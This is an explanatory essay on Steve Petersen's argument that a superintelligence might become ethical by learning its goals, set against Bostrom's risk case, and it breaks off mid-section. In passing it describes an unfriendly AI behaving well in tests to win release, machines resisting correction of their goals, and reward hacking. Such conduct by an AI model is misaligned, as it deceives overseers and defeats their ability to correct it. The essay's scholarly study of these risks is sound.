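# Steve Petersen's "Superintelligence as Superethical" argument

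## The claim, its target and the seven steps to be judged

"Superintelligence as Superethical" is a chapter by Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, in the essay collection *Robot Ethics 2.0* (2017). A superintelligence is an artificial mind far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Petersen argues that such a mind might well become ethical while working out what its own goals are, even if its builders never managed to program ethics into it. He calls a superintelligence "superethical" if it is an ideally good ethical reasoner. Petersen is responding to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, who warned in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that an advanced AI could wipe out humanity while pursuing a goal foreign to us.

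Oxford University Press lists the piece as chapter 21 of 24, in the part of the book on the future of AI and robotics. Petersen's curriculum vitae records a talk under the same title at New York University in autumn 2016. In the preprint of the chapter, *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) proposed to "play devil's advocate" with Bostrom's argument. He agreed with Bostrom that the problem deserves serious attention now, but he thought Bostrom had overestimated the risk and hoped to show this from principles Bostrom already accepts.

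Petersen claims that a superintelligence with a complicated goal would have to reason coherently to have that goal at all, and that ethical conduct would tend to follow. In a review of *Robot Ethics 2.0*, Anđelić (2017) treated this forecast as engineering advice, taking Petersen to mean that coherent reasoning is the most important thing to equip an AI with.

### Bostrom's argument

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) did not count the chess computer Deep Blue as a superintelligence because it was clever in only one narrow domain. He also excluded corporations and the scientific community because they are too loosely integrated to count as a single intellect. He thought AI might go from roughly human level to superintelligence in days rather than years, since it could improve its own code and hardware.

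What such a machine would do depends on its goals. Philosophers distinguish final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants because they help to achieve other goals. In *Machines learning values*, a follow-up to the chapter, Petersen (2020) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero came to value its queen more than its knights, because keeping the queen usually helps to win. But it sacrifices the queen when doing so wins the game, because the queen has only instrumental value to it and winning is its final goal.

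Bostrom's best-known illustration is the paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the 2003 paper, he suggests that a well-meaning team of programmers could create it by making a mistake in designing its goal system. It would then turn first the Earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip factories, without malice toward anyone. Petersen notes in his follow-up that no one thinks this particular machine is likely; the example shows how different an artificial mind's goals could be from ours.

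The philosopher John Danaher reconstructed the full argument of the 2014 book on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014). The argument starts from three claims. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, which would let it shape the future of life on Earth. It could have almost any final goal. Whatever that goal was, the superintelligence would probably have an instrumental reason to acquire resources without limit. Humans are made of useful atoms and depend on many more resources nearby. So the first superintelligence could have both the power and a reason to do things that lead to human extinction.

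Engineers could test the machine before releasing it, but Bostrom argued that a sufficiently intelligent unfriendly AI would behave well during the tests because good behavior is its best route to release. Danaher found this hard to accept, since it seems to imply that no amount of evidence from testing could ever rule the danger out. If Bostrom is even partly right, a good deal depends on what we can say beforehand about the goals a superintelligence is likely to have. In his chapter, Petersen tries to say something about those goals.

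### Possible goals and likely goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence does not settle an agent's goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) held that intelligence at almost any level "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal". He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He left open whether a fully rational agent would also need something like a sensitivity to moral facts, because a machine might lack that faculty and still plan very well. He allowed some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may not have the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent machine that strongly wanted to be stupid, and could rewrite itself, might not stay intelligent for long.

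The thesis belongs to an old dispute. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) places Bostrom close to David Hume, who held that skill at choosing means is compatible with any final goal. It places him at odds with Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, who hoped that such skill might lead to moral insight. Petersen partly shares their hope, but he tries to support it using Bostrom's own ideas.

The words "in principle" limit the thesis. Bostrom explained in a footnote that it concerns what is logically possible, and that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. It also does not establish which goals are likely, so Bostrom needs a further claim to turn it into a warning. In a passage that Danaher quotes from the book, Bostrom writes that the first superintelligence "could easily have non-anthropomorphic final goals", that is, goals quite unlike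 human ones. In the 2012 paper he calls it "probably technically easier" to build a machine that cares only about the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare.

Petersen mainly disputes the claim about likelihood. He says that ethical superintelligence is "more probable than [Bostrom] allows", and the word "orthogonality" does not appear in his preprint. In the 2020 follow-up he fully accepts the other claim, that a superintelligence could in principle value ever more paperclips. One can therefore accept both the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom worded it and Petersen's conclusion.

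Petersen's argument is in some tension with the orthogonality thesis if the thesis is read more strongly than its wording requires. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes two versions. The weak version holds that, for more or less any pairing of intelligence and final goal, the two are compatible in some environment. The strong version holds that they are compatible in every environment. If Petersen is right that a superintelligence with human makers and a complicated goal to learn will be drawn toward what those makers intended, and if that pull were strong enough to exclude hostile goals altogether, the strong version would be false. This would not refute the weak version.

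### The seven steps

At the end of the chapter Petersen lists five claims that he takes from Bostrom, adds one of his own, and finishes with a conditional statement about what ethics is. Set out separately, they make seven steps:

1. Typical final goals are underspecified: their wording leaves open what would count as achieving them. Petersen points to Bostrom's cases of "perverse instantiation", in which a machine fulfils the letter of its goal in a way nobody wanted. Told to make us smile, it paralyzes our facial muscles.
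2. A superintelligence must learn an underspecified final goal, because programmers cannot write all the missing detail in advance. Bostrom's proposals for giving an AI human values all involve learning of some kind.
3. The best way to learn a final goal is coherence reasoning, which means adjusting beliefs and goals to fit one another as well as possible, with none treated as beyond revision. Petersen sees this in AI-VL, the value-learning model that Bostrom favors.
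4. Coherence requires consistency with one's own future final goals. This rests on what Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, the instrumental reason that most agents have to keep their present final goals.
5. The consistency extends to all successors, meaning later selves, copies and descendants that carry the same goals forward. Bostrom's phrase for such a series is a "teleological thread".
6. It also extends backward, to the intentions of predecessors, including the humans who built the machine. This is Petersen's addition.
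7. Coherence reasoning over everyone's goals is ethical reasoning.

Describing the first five steps as "from Bostrom" could mislead. Petersen writes that various ideas in Bostrom's book "suggest" them, but Bostrom may not be committed to them. He could regard AI-VL as the most promising way to teach a machine human values and still deny that every superintelligence with a complicated goal would work like that. Where he does agree, it would be awkward for him to reject Petersen's conclusion, but his agreement doesn't support the steps for a reader who doesn't share his picture of goal-directed machines.

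The argument is also limited to superintelligences whose final goals are too complicated to program directly, and Petersen admits that this leaves out an important possibility. Someone might specify a prototype paperclip exactly, by alloy, shape and size, and the goal of maximizing the number of such objects might be enough to get a superintelligence going. Petersen writes that "we would still be in serious trouble" in that case. He is inclined to think that a superintelligence with a simple goal may be impossible, but he does not rely on this. Bostrom's example of the decimals of pi looks like a harder case for him than paperclips, since a short program can define them exactly.

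### The 30% estimate

Petersen puts "about a 30% chance" on the claim that superintelligences will automatically be superethical. He says this is lower than the estimate he would have given before reading Bostrom's book, and probably much higher than Bostrom's own. He gives no calculation, but he observes that each claim in the argument is plausible and that it is considerably less plausible that all of them are true.

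The 30% is most naturally read as confidence in the general claim that superintelligences as a class tend to become ethical automatically, not as a separate chance for each new superintelligence. The remaining 70% includes the possibility that people succeed in making superintelligences ethical when they would not become so automatically, so it is not a forecast of catastrophe.

Petersen thought a 30% chance that a superintelligence would automatically be ethical would be enough to change significantly how we allocate resources. Spending on AI safety has an opportunity cost. He noted in 2016 that donors in the effective altruism movement, who try to give where evidence shows the most benefit, were diverting funds to it that would otherwise have gone to saving people from starvation. Excessive caution could also do harm if it delayed a friendly superintelligence that could end famine or cancer.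 Bostrom had made a similar point in 2003, when he concluded that the way to minimize overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

A rough calculation suggests a smaller effect than that. Suppose a donor believes that a dollar spent on AI safety does ten times as much good as a dollar spent on famine relief, assuming that a superintelligence is certain to turn out badly without intervention. If she then accepts Petersen's 30% chance that the machine would be ethical anyway, and safety work achieves nothing in those cases, the ratio falls from ten to seven, so she should still fund AI safety. The estimate would change the decision of a donor for whom the two causes were already close. Petersen himself ends by advising that we "tread very carefully".

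He has since grown more worried. In a note to the 2020 follow-up, he called the chapter the best comfort he could concoct in response to Bostrom, but "pretty cold" comfort. He discussed writing it in The 92 Report's *Steve Petersen, From Improv to Philosophy of AI*, an interview recorded a few weeks after the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in 2025. He said that while writing his reply he found Bostrom had already blocked his objections. He now counts himself among the "so called Doomers". His curriculum vitae lists several grants for research on AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals we want them to have. The latest is from Open Philanthropy for 2025 to 2027. His increased worry does not show that any particular step is wrong, but it is a reason not to quote the 30% as his present view.

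### How to judge a chain of steps

An argument of this form delivers its conclusion only if every step holds. To estimate the chance of that, one gives the first step a probability, then gives each later step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplies:

P(all seven) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × … × P(7, given 1 to 6)

Petersen assigns no probabilities to the separate steps, so these figures are only illustrative. If each step has a probability of 84%, the probability that all seven hold is about 30%, which happens to match his estimate. At 90% each it is about 48%, and at 70% each about 8%. So someone can find every step quite likely and still be right to doubt the conclusion.

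The steps need not be equally doubtful. Six steps at 95% and one at 40% give about 29%, almost the same total as seven at 84%, and a reader with those estimates should spend most of her effort on the one weak step. The condition about complicated goals lowers the result further. If there is an 80% chance that a superintelligence's final goal is complicated enough for the argument to apply, the steps would have to average about 87% to bring the total back to 30%.

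The word "given" in the formula matters. Someone who already accepts that consistency extends to an agent's successors may find it fairly easy to believe that it also extends to its predecessors, though the second idea would have seemed odd by itself. Multiplying the probabilities that each step seems to have in isolation would therefore make the argument look weaker than it is. Splitting one claim into several also makes an argument look weaker, unless one raises the probabilities of the pieces to compensate. Without that adjustment, Petersen's argument would look worse in twelve steps than in seven for no good reason.

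The seven steps are one of several possible routes to an ethical superintelligence. Some philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant hold that being a coherent agent is enough to make one ethical, a view Petersen calls highly controversial. People might also build ethical goals in on purpose. Bostrom allowed in 2012 that deliberate effort might achieve this, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, counted the belief that ethical behavior is especially hard to implement among the flaws in Bostrom's analysis. To include such routes, one adds the chance that a superintelligence is ethical even though the seven-step argument fails. If the argument has a 30% chance of being sound, and the other routes would succeed in a fifth of the remaining cases, the total chance of an ethical superintelligence is 30% plus 14%, or 44%.

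## How a machine could learn its final goal: steps one to three

### What counts as a paperclip

Step one is the claim that typical final goals are underspecified. Petersen's main example is the paperclip maximizer's goal. Petersen asks whether staples count as paperclips, or C-clamps, or clips only 20 nanometers long, too small to hold ordinary paper. Clips that snap at the first use and exact copies inside a computer simulation are also doubtful cases. Someone buying a box of paperclips never has to settle these questions, but a machine trying to make as many as possible does, because if tiny or simulated clips count, making them may be by far the easiest way to raise the total.

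Petersen's most important question is whether an object must have some chance of being useful to count as a paperclip. If the machine turned everything on Earth, including all the paper and all the people, into objects exactly like the paperclips on our desks, no one could use them to clip anything. If paperclips must be potentially useful, these objects would not count, and the machine would have a reason to leave some paper and people in existence. Petersen says only that it would be "considerably less threatening". It might still decide that a small captive population of office workers was enough to make its clips useful.

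These examples show that the English phrase "maximize paperclips" is vague, but a program described by that phrase can still be exact. The computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, points to a gap between a goal in the ordinary sense and a utility function, a measurable quantity that a program maximizes. A running program might classify every possible object as a paperclip or not, even if nobody ever considered the odd cases. One can read Bostrom's examples of perverse instantiation this way. The machine that paralyzes our faces to make us smile may have a definite goal that differs from the one its makers had in mind. Such a machine has nothing left to learn about its goal, so step two would not apply to it.

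Petersen makes an exception for goals simple enough to program exactly, such as the precisely specified prototype paperclip. He doubts that a superintelligence could have such a goal, mainly because a goal may get part of its content from the means an agent has for pursuing it, so a mind with a vast range of means would have a complicated goal. A remark in his 2020 follow-up weakens this argument. He points out that a system that behaves as if it valued paperclips above everything is no less dangerous if philosophers deny that it has genuine values. The same is true of a system that behaves as if it had a simple goal.

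In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2020) argues that Petersen did not need to make the exception, because no definition is free of theory. A meter, for example, is the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so its definition relies on the physics behind "light", "vacuum" and "second". If that physics turned out to be wrong, the machine would have to reinterpret its goal or abandon it as meaningless. Totschnig compares this to receiving an instruction today that mentions phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. We could read the instruction as its writers understood it and conclude that no one can carry it out, or we could ask what they would have meant if they had known modern chemistry, which would involve guessing at their wishes.

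Totschnig concludes that both the fear of a paperclip AI and the hope of keeping a superhuman AI under our control are unfounded. His argument about definitions doesn't show that the fear is unfounded. When Einstein's physics replaced Newton's, it made no practical difference in a factory to which pieces of wire are three centimeters long. Similarly, a machine with a better theory of metals could go on making the same objects. Totschnig also says that we cannot predict how a superhuman AI would come to understand the words of its goal, which would mean we cannot predict that its understanding would be harmless.

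Totschnig also argues, he thinks incontrovertibly, that a general intelligence would know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, so it would not pursue a goal that none of the values it recognized supported. But Bostrom had already allowed for a mind that plans very well without being sensitive to such reasons. Totschnig does not show that a machine that understood the idea of a justified goal would care whether its own was justified.

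Dennis, replying to Totschnig, agreed that it is hard to imagine something both superintelligent and so rigid about what a paperclip is, but she was not convinced that "this failure of imagination is necessarily a non-existence argument". That seems right, and it leaves Petersen's exception in place. The exception also holds for the decimals of pi, whose definition does not depend on physics, although a machine with the goal of computing them would still need some criterion for what counts as having computed one.

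### Hume's dilemma

In step two, Petersen argues that a superintelligence must learn an underspecified final goal. Learning an instrumental goal is routine. His example in the 2020 paper is an animal's goal of gathering purple berries, which is both an instruction and a guess that the berries will help the animal eat and survive. If the berries make it sick, the animal learns that the guess was wrong and can drop the goal. A final goal doesn't include a guess about how to get anything else, so it is hard to see how experience could correct it.

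Petersen calls this problem Hume's dilemma, after David Hume's view that beliefs cannot change our goals unless some other goal is already in the background. Suppose the paperclip maximizer changes its final goal. If it has a reason for the change, the old goal must have fallen short by some standard, and that standard seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary, like damage to its memory from a cosmic ray, and an arbitrary change is not learning. The machine has not learned a final goal either way. Programmers cannot write a complicated goal in advance either, so it begins to seem that no machine could have one.

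Yet people seem to learn final goals. In Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, the miser Ebenezer Scrooge stops caring about hoarding money and starts caring about spreading good cheer. We think that his basic values have changed and that he is better for it. One could say instead that Scrooge always wanted to be happy and has found a better way to achieve that. Petersen accepts either description. He agrees with Aristotle that calling happiness the chief good is a platitude and that we still need a clearer account of what happiness is. When a goal is that vague, Petersen sees no sharp line between working out what it is and finding the means to it.

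This answer comes from specificationism, the view that we can reason about final goals by making vague ones more precise. The philosopher Elijah Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, illustrates it with Aramis, a transport system on which French government bodies and a contractor spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. A passenger would enter a destination and ride there without changing or stopping. Someone stuck in traffic might say that we should build it, and Millgram's reply is "build what?" Suppliers could not bid on a part until somebody had designed the system, and designing it meant settling the details of what people wanted.

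This doesn't obviously escape the dilemma. In *Specifying ends*, Henry Richardson considers the objection that even if we can talk about deliberating over final goals without contradiction, it doesn't follow that changing them through deliberation is rational. A follower of Hume could say that the designers of Aramis chose between designs by cost, safety and comfort, which they cared about before they started.

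London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, offer a partial answer. They prove that, under broad conditions, an agent can expect to do better by refining its values before it acts. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both claim it. At first each sees only two options, dividing the orange or fighting over it. Then they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so they can divide it in a way that suits both.

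In their model, an agent cannot expect refinement to raise or lower its overall valuation of an act. Suppose it values an act at 10 and then discovers two equally likely versions of it, worth 14 and 6. The average is still 10, but the agent can now choose the version worth 14. This shows why an agent might want to make a vague goal more precise, even without an outside standard.

London and Mohseni say they are modeling more precise versions of commitments the agent already has, and they exclude experiences that transform an agent's preferences. This limits how much step two can support Petersen's argument. Scrooge could go from pursuing money to pursuing good cheer because both could count as happiness. If his final goal had been to own exactly ten thousand gold sovereigns, he would have had nothing to specify.

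Petersen thinks it would be worse to give a superintelligence a precise goal than a vague one, though he admits that choosing a vague goal on purpose seems unwise. Human values are complex and vague, so any goal simple enough for us to program exactly would almost certainly differ from them. The paperclip maximizer, for example, would be dangerous even though its final goal is entirely predictable.

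### Coherence as a calculation

A machine that can make its goal more precise still needs a way to choose between the possible versions. In step three, Petersen proposes that it choose by coherence. If the machine's goal both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometers, part of that goal has to change. If the machine believes that a certain material does not exist, it should not aim to make clips from it. Its goals also influence its beliefs, since a machine that aims to make strong, light clips has a reason to study materials science.

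Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, turned this idea into a calculation. The task is to accept some elements of a set, which can be beliefs, goals or actions, and reject the rest. A positive constraint links two elements that fit together, and accepting both or rejecting both satisfies it. A negative constraint links two elements that conflict, and accepting one and rejecting the other satisfies it. Each constraint has a numerical weight for its strength. The most coherent choice is the one with the highest total weight of satisfied constraints.

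To see how this might work for a paperclip maximizer, consider five elements:

- H: evidence of what the designers wanted
- R: a reward for making more clips
- D: "a clip must be usable"
- E: "anything of this shape is a clip"
- F: "turn all matter into clips"

The machine accepts H and R from the start and has to decide about the other three. The table compares the two best options using invented weights.

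| Constraint | Weight | Accept E and F, reject D | Accept D, reject E and F |
|---|---|---|---|
| H–D (positive) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| E–F (positive) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| R–F (positive) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D–E (negative) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D–F (negative) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 14 | 13 |

Accepting D alone still earns 3 points for the link between E and F, because the machine rejects both. None of the other six combinations scores more than 9, so with these weights the machine turns all matter into clips. If the link between H and D has a weight of 4 instead of 2, accepting D scores 15 against 14, and the machine makes usable clips. The two machines differ only in that weight, so the method alone does not make the goal friendly. Petersen also needs a reason to think that evidence about the designers' intentions will have enough weight.

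Checking every combination is impractical for larger problems, since 100 elements have about 10³⁰ combinations. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that the general problem belongs to a class for which computer scientists believe no efficient exact method exists. They describe an approximate method that guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible score. But a method with that guarantee could still settle on the opposite goal, because in the example above, accepting D scores 13 out of a possible 14, or about 93%.

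Petersen sees the same structure in a machine with several reward signals. A maximizer that gets its reward from camera images of paperclips might just stare at photographs. If it also needed other signals, faking them all would be harder, and it would have to learn how to trade them off, which is again a problem of weighted constraints. His 2020 proposal for designing a value learner builds on this idea. Instead of Thagard and Verbeurgt's version of coherence, he says he leans toward one based on minimum description length, which favors theories that allow the shortest overall description of the data. Unless the evidence for usability was strong enough to justify a longer description, this version might favor counting anything of the right shape as a clip, because describing a usable clip also involves describing paper and people.

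### Whether AI-VL is coherence reasoning

Petersen's main evidence that Bostrom already accepts step three is AI-VL, Bostrom's value-learning model. It adapts a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey, which LessWrong's *value learning* page summarizes. Dewey suggested giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions, with a probability for each, in place of a single utility function. The value of a possible world *w* is then

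Û(*w*) = U₁(*w*) × P(U₁ is right, given *w*) + U₂(*w*) × P(U₂ is right, given *w*) + …

with one term for each candidate. What makes a candidate "right" is a separate standard that Bostrom calls the value criterion. The machine also estimates how likely each action is to lead to each world, and it chooses the action with the highest expected value.

Suppose the machine is considering two candidate goals, one that counts every object shaped like a paperclip and one that counts only usable clips. In one world, an ordinary factory makes a million usable clips. In another, the machine has turned everything into 100 million clips that no one can use. The machine is 97% confident that only usable clips count, whichever world it considers. Measured in millions of clips, the factory world is worth 1 (0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 1) and the world of useless clips is worth 3 (0.03 × 100 + 0.97 × 0). The machine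 therefore prefers the world of useless clips, even though it is 97% confident that this world is worthless.

Rescaling each candidate so that the better of the two worlds scores 1 makes the factory worth about 0.97 and the other world 0.03, which reverses the preference. The formula does not determine the scale, so someone has to choose it, just as someone has to choose the weights in a coherence calculation.

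Petersen wrote in 2016 that AI-VL "is basically a coherence reasoning system", because the machine uses its beliefs to work out its goals and its goals to decide which beliefs to form. He acknowledged that the model is not ready to use. Bostrom called it "wildly computationally intractable", and no one knows how to specify a detailed value criterion that we could largely control.

But in Bostrom's description of the model, learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal", not the goal itself. In one of his examples, the machine's final goal is to realize whatever values he has described in a sealed envelope. It can study Bostrom and guess at what he wrote, and it has little reason to harm us in the meantime, since that would probably go against those values. *Superintelligence 21*, an online reading-group guide to the book, compares such a machine to someone who wants to help a friend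 but doesn't yet know what she needs.

The guide also contrasts value learning with learning by reward. If an AI's owner calls some of its actions "friendly", a machine that treats the word as its reward will try to hear it as often as possible. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something else it cares about, so tricking the owner into saying it would only make the evidence less reliable. This advantage depends on the machine never revising the value criterion, but coherence reasoning, as Petersen defines it, normally leaves everything open to revision. By that definition, AI-VL is at most a partial example of coherence reasoning, so Bostrom can favor AI-VL without accepting step three.

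In the 2020 paper, Petersen accepts that a value learner may have a fixed goal in Bostrom's sense, and says we could regard maximal coherence as "the true, final, fixed, unlearnable goal" of such an agent. In the earlier chapter, he had answered Hume's dilemma by describing coherence as too formal to count as a goal. Treating coherence as the final goal still leaves the machine free to revise everything else.

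He adds that an agent could not seek coherence for its own sake. It must already have other goals, such as a desire for food or for images of paperclips, which it can try to satisfy coherently. The five-element example shows why. If the machine no longer has to accept H and R, it can satisfy all the constraints, for a score of 16, by rejecting H and D and accepting R, E and F. It can also score 16 by doing the reverse. Swapping all the accepted and rejected elements never changes the score, so coherence alone gives no reason to prefer a goal to its opposite.

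Thagard and Verbeurgt deal with this by giving some elements priority. In science these are the results of observation and experiment, which connect a theory to the world. They admit that the problem is more serious in ethics, where it is less clear what should have priority. The machine could also use its freedom to settle on whichever version of its goal was easiest to achieve, like a person who cannot reach the grapes and decides that she never wanted them. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking. To prevent it, the designers' intentions must place a constraint on the machine that it cannot simply reason away. Petersen tries to find this constraint in how an agent must treat its own future and past.

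## From consistency over time to concern for everyone: steps four to seven

Kantian philosophers hold that being a coherent agent is enough to make one ethical, and Petersen names Christine Korsgaard as perhaps the best defender of this view. If they are right, and if a mind must be coherent to be intelligent, then every superintelligence will be ethical and the last four steps of the argument are unnecessary.

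Petersen does not rely on this shortcut. He cites Gibbard's (1999) reply to Korsgaard, *Morality as consistency in living*, in which Gibbard says it seems possible for a thoroughly coherent Caligula to seek to cause as much suffering as he can. Such an emperor could plan well, hold true beliefs and never waver. Even someone who accepts Korsgaard's starting point has to work out which morality follows from it. Cummiskey (2011), in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, praises her account of why morality is rationally necessary but focuses on her reason for rejecting theories that judge acts by their outcomes.

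Petersen thinks coherence leads to ethics only when combined with certain "arcane but crucial beliefs" about what makes an agent the same agent over time. He expects any superintelligence to have these beliefs.

### Hortense and her Tuesdays

Petersen's argument for step four, consistency with one's own future final goals, begins with a man Derek Parfit imagined in 1984. The man cares about his future experiences in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. He would therefore choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday, even though he will mind the pain as much as anyone when Tuesday arrives. This preference, known as Future-Tuesday Indifference, does not depend on any false belief.

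Parfit concluded that some final goals are irrational. If so, turning conscious beings into paperclips might be another irrational goal, and we might hope that a superintelligence would not have it. Bostrom answered that Parfit's man could still be excellent at planning and choosing how to reach his goals, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence.

Petersen replies that Bostrom's own principle of goal-content integrity counts against the man, since an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later. To show the conflict, he borrows the character Hortense from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense has Future-Tuesday Indifference, so she books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so she might hire thugs to carry her to the appointment, but her Tuesday self will know every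 detail of the plan. Petersen thinks Hortense seems to change her final goals twice a week, and Street is tempted to describe her as two agents at war in one body.

It is less clear that Hortense violates Bostrom's principle of goal-content integrity, which gives her a reason to prevent her goal from changing if she can. If she cannot stop herself from caring on Tuesdays, hiring thugs may be the next best way to protect her Monday goal. Petersen's charge of instrumental irrationality holds only if she could have kept her goal steady but did not.

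Street was defending Future-Tuesday Indifference, and she described a coherent version of it. In her version, a man changes psychologically every seven days because of a bizarre evolutionary history. On Tuesdays he still feels pain but is perfectly calm about it. Petersen accepts that this man is coherent, because he is always avoiding the distress that pain normally causes.

Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, objected that such a man does not care about Tuesdays as such. He proposed a purer case, in which the man's psychology is the same every day. A machine will give him either intense suffering on Tuesday, perhaps while he believes it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. Someone truly indifferent to Tuesdays must choose the Tuesday suffering. Chappell finds this choice just as irrational, but he relies on intuition. Because this man's preferences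 never change, he has no future self to plot against, so consistency over time does not rule out his way of life as it does Hortense's.

Step four does not rule out a paperclip maximizer either, since that machine's goal can stay the same over time. Consistency makes such a machine more dangerous by giving it a reason to resist anyone who tries to correct its goal. Petersen uses step four as a base for the later steps and does not claim that it makes a goal good.

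When a machine is still learning its goal, as in AI-VL, goal-content integrity applies to the standard by which it learns, not to its current guesses about the goal. Whether this is good for humans depends on the standard. Bostrom suggests that people, too, often let their values drift because they do not know exactly what those values are and want their beliefs about them to improve.

### Whether an agent must keep its goals

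Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the ends it has, but not to preserve those ends. An agent that abandons an end will later fail to achieve it, but by then the end is no longer its own, so the agent never neglects the means to an end it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes a similar idea, the "wide-scope" view of what rationality requires. In that view, someone who has an end but does not intend the necessary means can correct this either by intending the means or by dropping the end.

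A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* adapted an example about a woman called Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. According to Southan and his colleagues, she can leave the button alone without being irrational, because she paints on the first day and no longer wants a blue wall on the second. The critic replied that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall blue then and can see that she must keep the goal to finish the job.

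Whether an agent keeps its goal can depend on how it evaluates its future, as another participant in the discussion pointed out. Consider a machine that makes 10 paperclips a day. Tonight it can switch to valuing cakes, and tomorrow it would then make 30 cakes and no paperclips. If it judges both days by its current goal, keeping that goal is worth 20 and switching is worth 10. If it judges each day by the goal it will have on that day, and counts a cake as equal to a paperclip, keeping the goal is still worth 20 but switching is worth 40. A machine that judges the first way keeps its goal, while one that judges the second way switches and, if it could, would adopt whatever goal was easiest to achieve.

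Southan answered that he was not assuming either kind of agent. He agreed that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and claimed only that dropping it is not irrational. The critics seem right about a machine that judges the future by its present goals, which is the kind Bostrom has in mind. But then step four describes only how some machines evaluate their futures, and Petersen needs coherence to require evaluating them that way.

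Even a machine of that kind does not always have reason to keep its goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers a superintelligence whose desires we treat as random because we know nothing about them. In one of his examples, it can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that it will choose the first prize. Two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping its desires, so if each outcome is equally likely to be the one it now prefers most, it keeps them two times out of three.

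Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible of the instrumental goals Bostrom lists, but he gives a counterexample. In it, a machine wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes the machine want to press the right one instead, and pressing the right button restores the original desire. The machine's best plan is to press the left button and let its goal change.

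Bostrom recognized more realistic exceptions. An agent might adopt the final goal of honoring its earlier commitments, and let others verify this, so that they will trade with it. It might also discard part of a goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. He is also not committed to the idea that intelligent agents seek coherence everywhere. Someone with incoherent beliefs about probabilities can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but Bostrom notes that an agent who never bets may have little reason to fix such beliefs. So the instrumental reasons in his account support consistency where it benefits the agent, but not the unlimited coherence reasoning that would take a machine from its own goals to everyone's.

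### Copies and persons

In step five, Petersen extends consistency to all of an agent's successors. Among humans, it is usually obvious who someone's future self is because each of us has one body, but software can move between machines and make exact duplicates of itself. Bostrom suggested that advanced programs might also swap memories, download skills and rewrite their personalities. A population of them might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. For some purposes, it might then be better to group the processes by their final goals, as teleological threads.

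Suppose a program plans at noon to order some wire at one o'clock, and at half past twelve it splits into two identical copies. There may be no fact about which copy is the program that made the plan, but the plan succeeds whichever copy orders the wire. For Petersen, a machine pursuing a goal therefore doesn't need to distinguish its future self from a descendant on the same thread.

Petersen connects this to an older project in ethics. Thomas Nagel and Parfit both tried to extend our concern for our future selves to other people. The standard objection is that I am later compensated for what I give up for my future self, but not for what I give up for someone else. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and he saw no way to prove that it should not affect what it is rational to pursue. Parfit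 tried to show that the distinction is less deep than it looks. Petersen thinks that copying software illustrates this vividly, provided that software can be intelligent and have moral value. When a program splits into copies, there may be no answer to which copy receives the compensation.

This is a good argument against an egoist, whose goal is that *he* should do well. If no sharp line separates him from others, he loses his reason for caring only about himself. But a paperclip maximizer is not an egoist. Its goal doesn't refer to itself or to who makes the paperclips, so that goal can stay the same if it learns that persons have no sharp boundaries. The same is true of Gibbard's Caligula, if he wants suffering everywhere, including his own.

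Teleological threads also seem to exclude the beings whom ethics should include. A copy of the machine that wants paperclips is on the machine's thread, but a person who wants the machine to stop is not. Sorting agents by their goals replaces the division between bodies with a division between those who share a goal and those who don't.

Petersen answers that this line is not sharp either, at least while complex goals are still being worked out. If neither the machine nor its potential predecessors have settled their final goals, then in his words "there are just a lot of goals", and there is no prior fact about how far they share a thread.

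His answer is strongest for a machine that starts with almost no idea of its goal. A machine can be unsure about a borderline case, such as whether 20-nanometer clips count, and still be sure that its goal concerns clips and not the survival of opera. The answer also applies only while the machine is still learning its goal. If it finishes, whatever it has left out will be outside its thread. Petersen therefore needs a reason for the machine to fill the gaps in its goal with other people's goals while it is still learning.

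### Looking back to the makers

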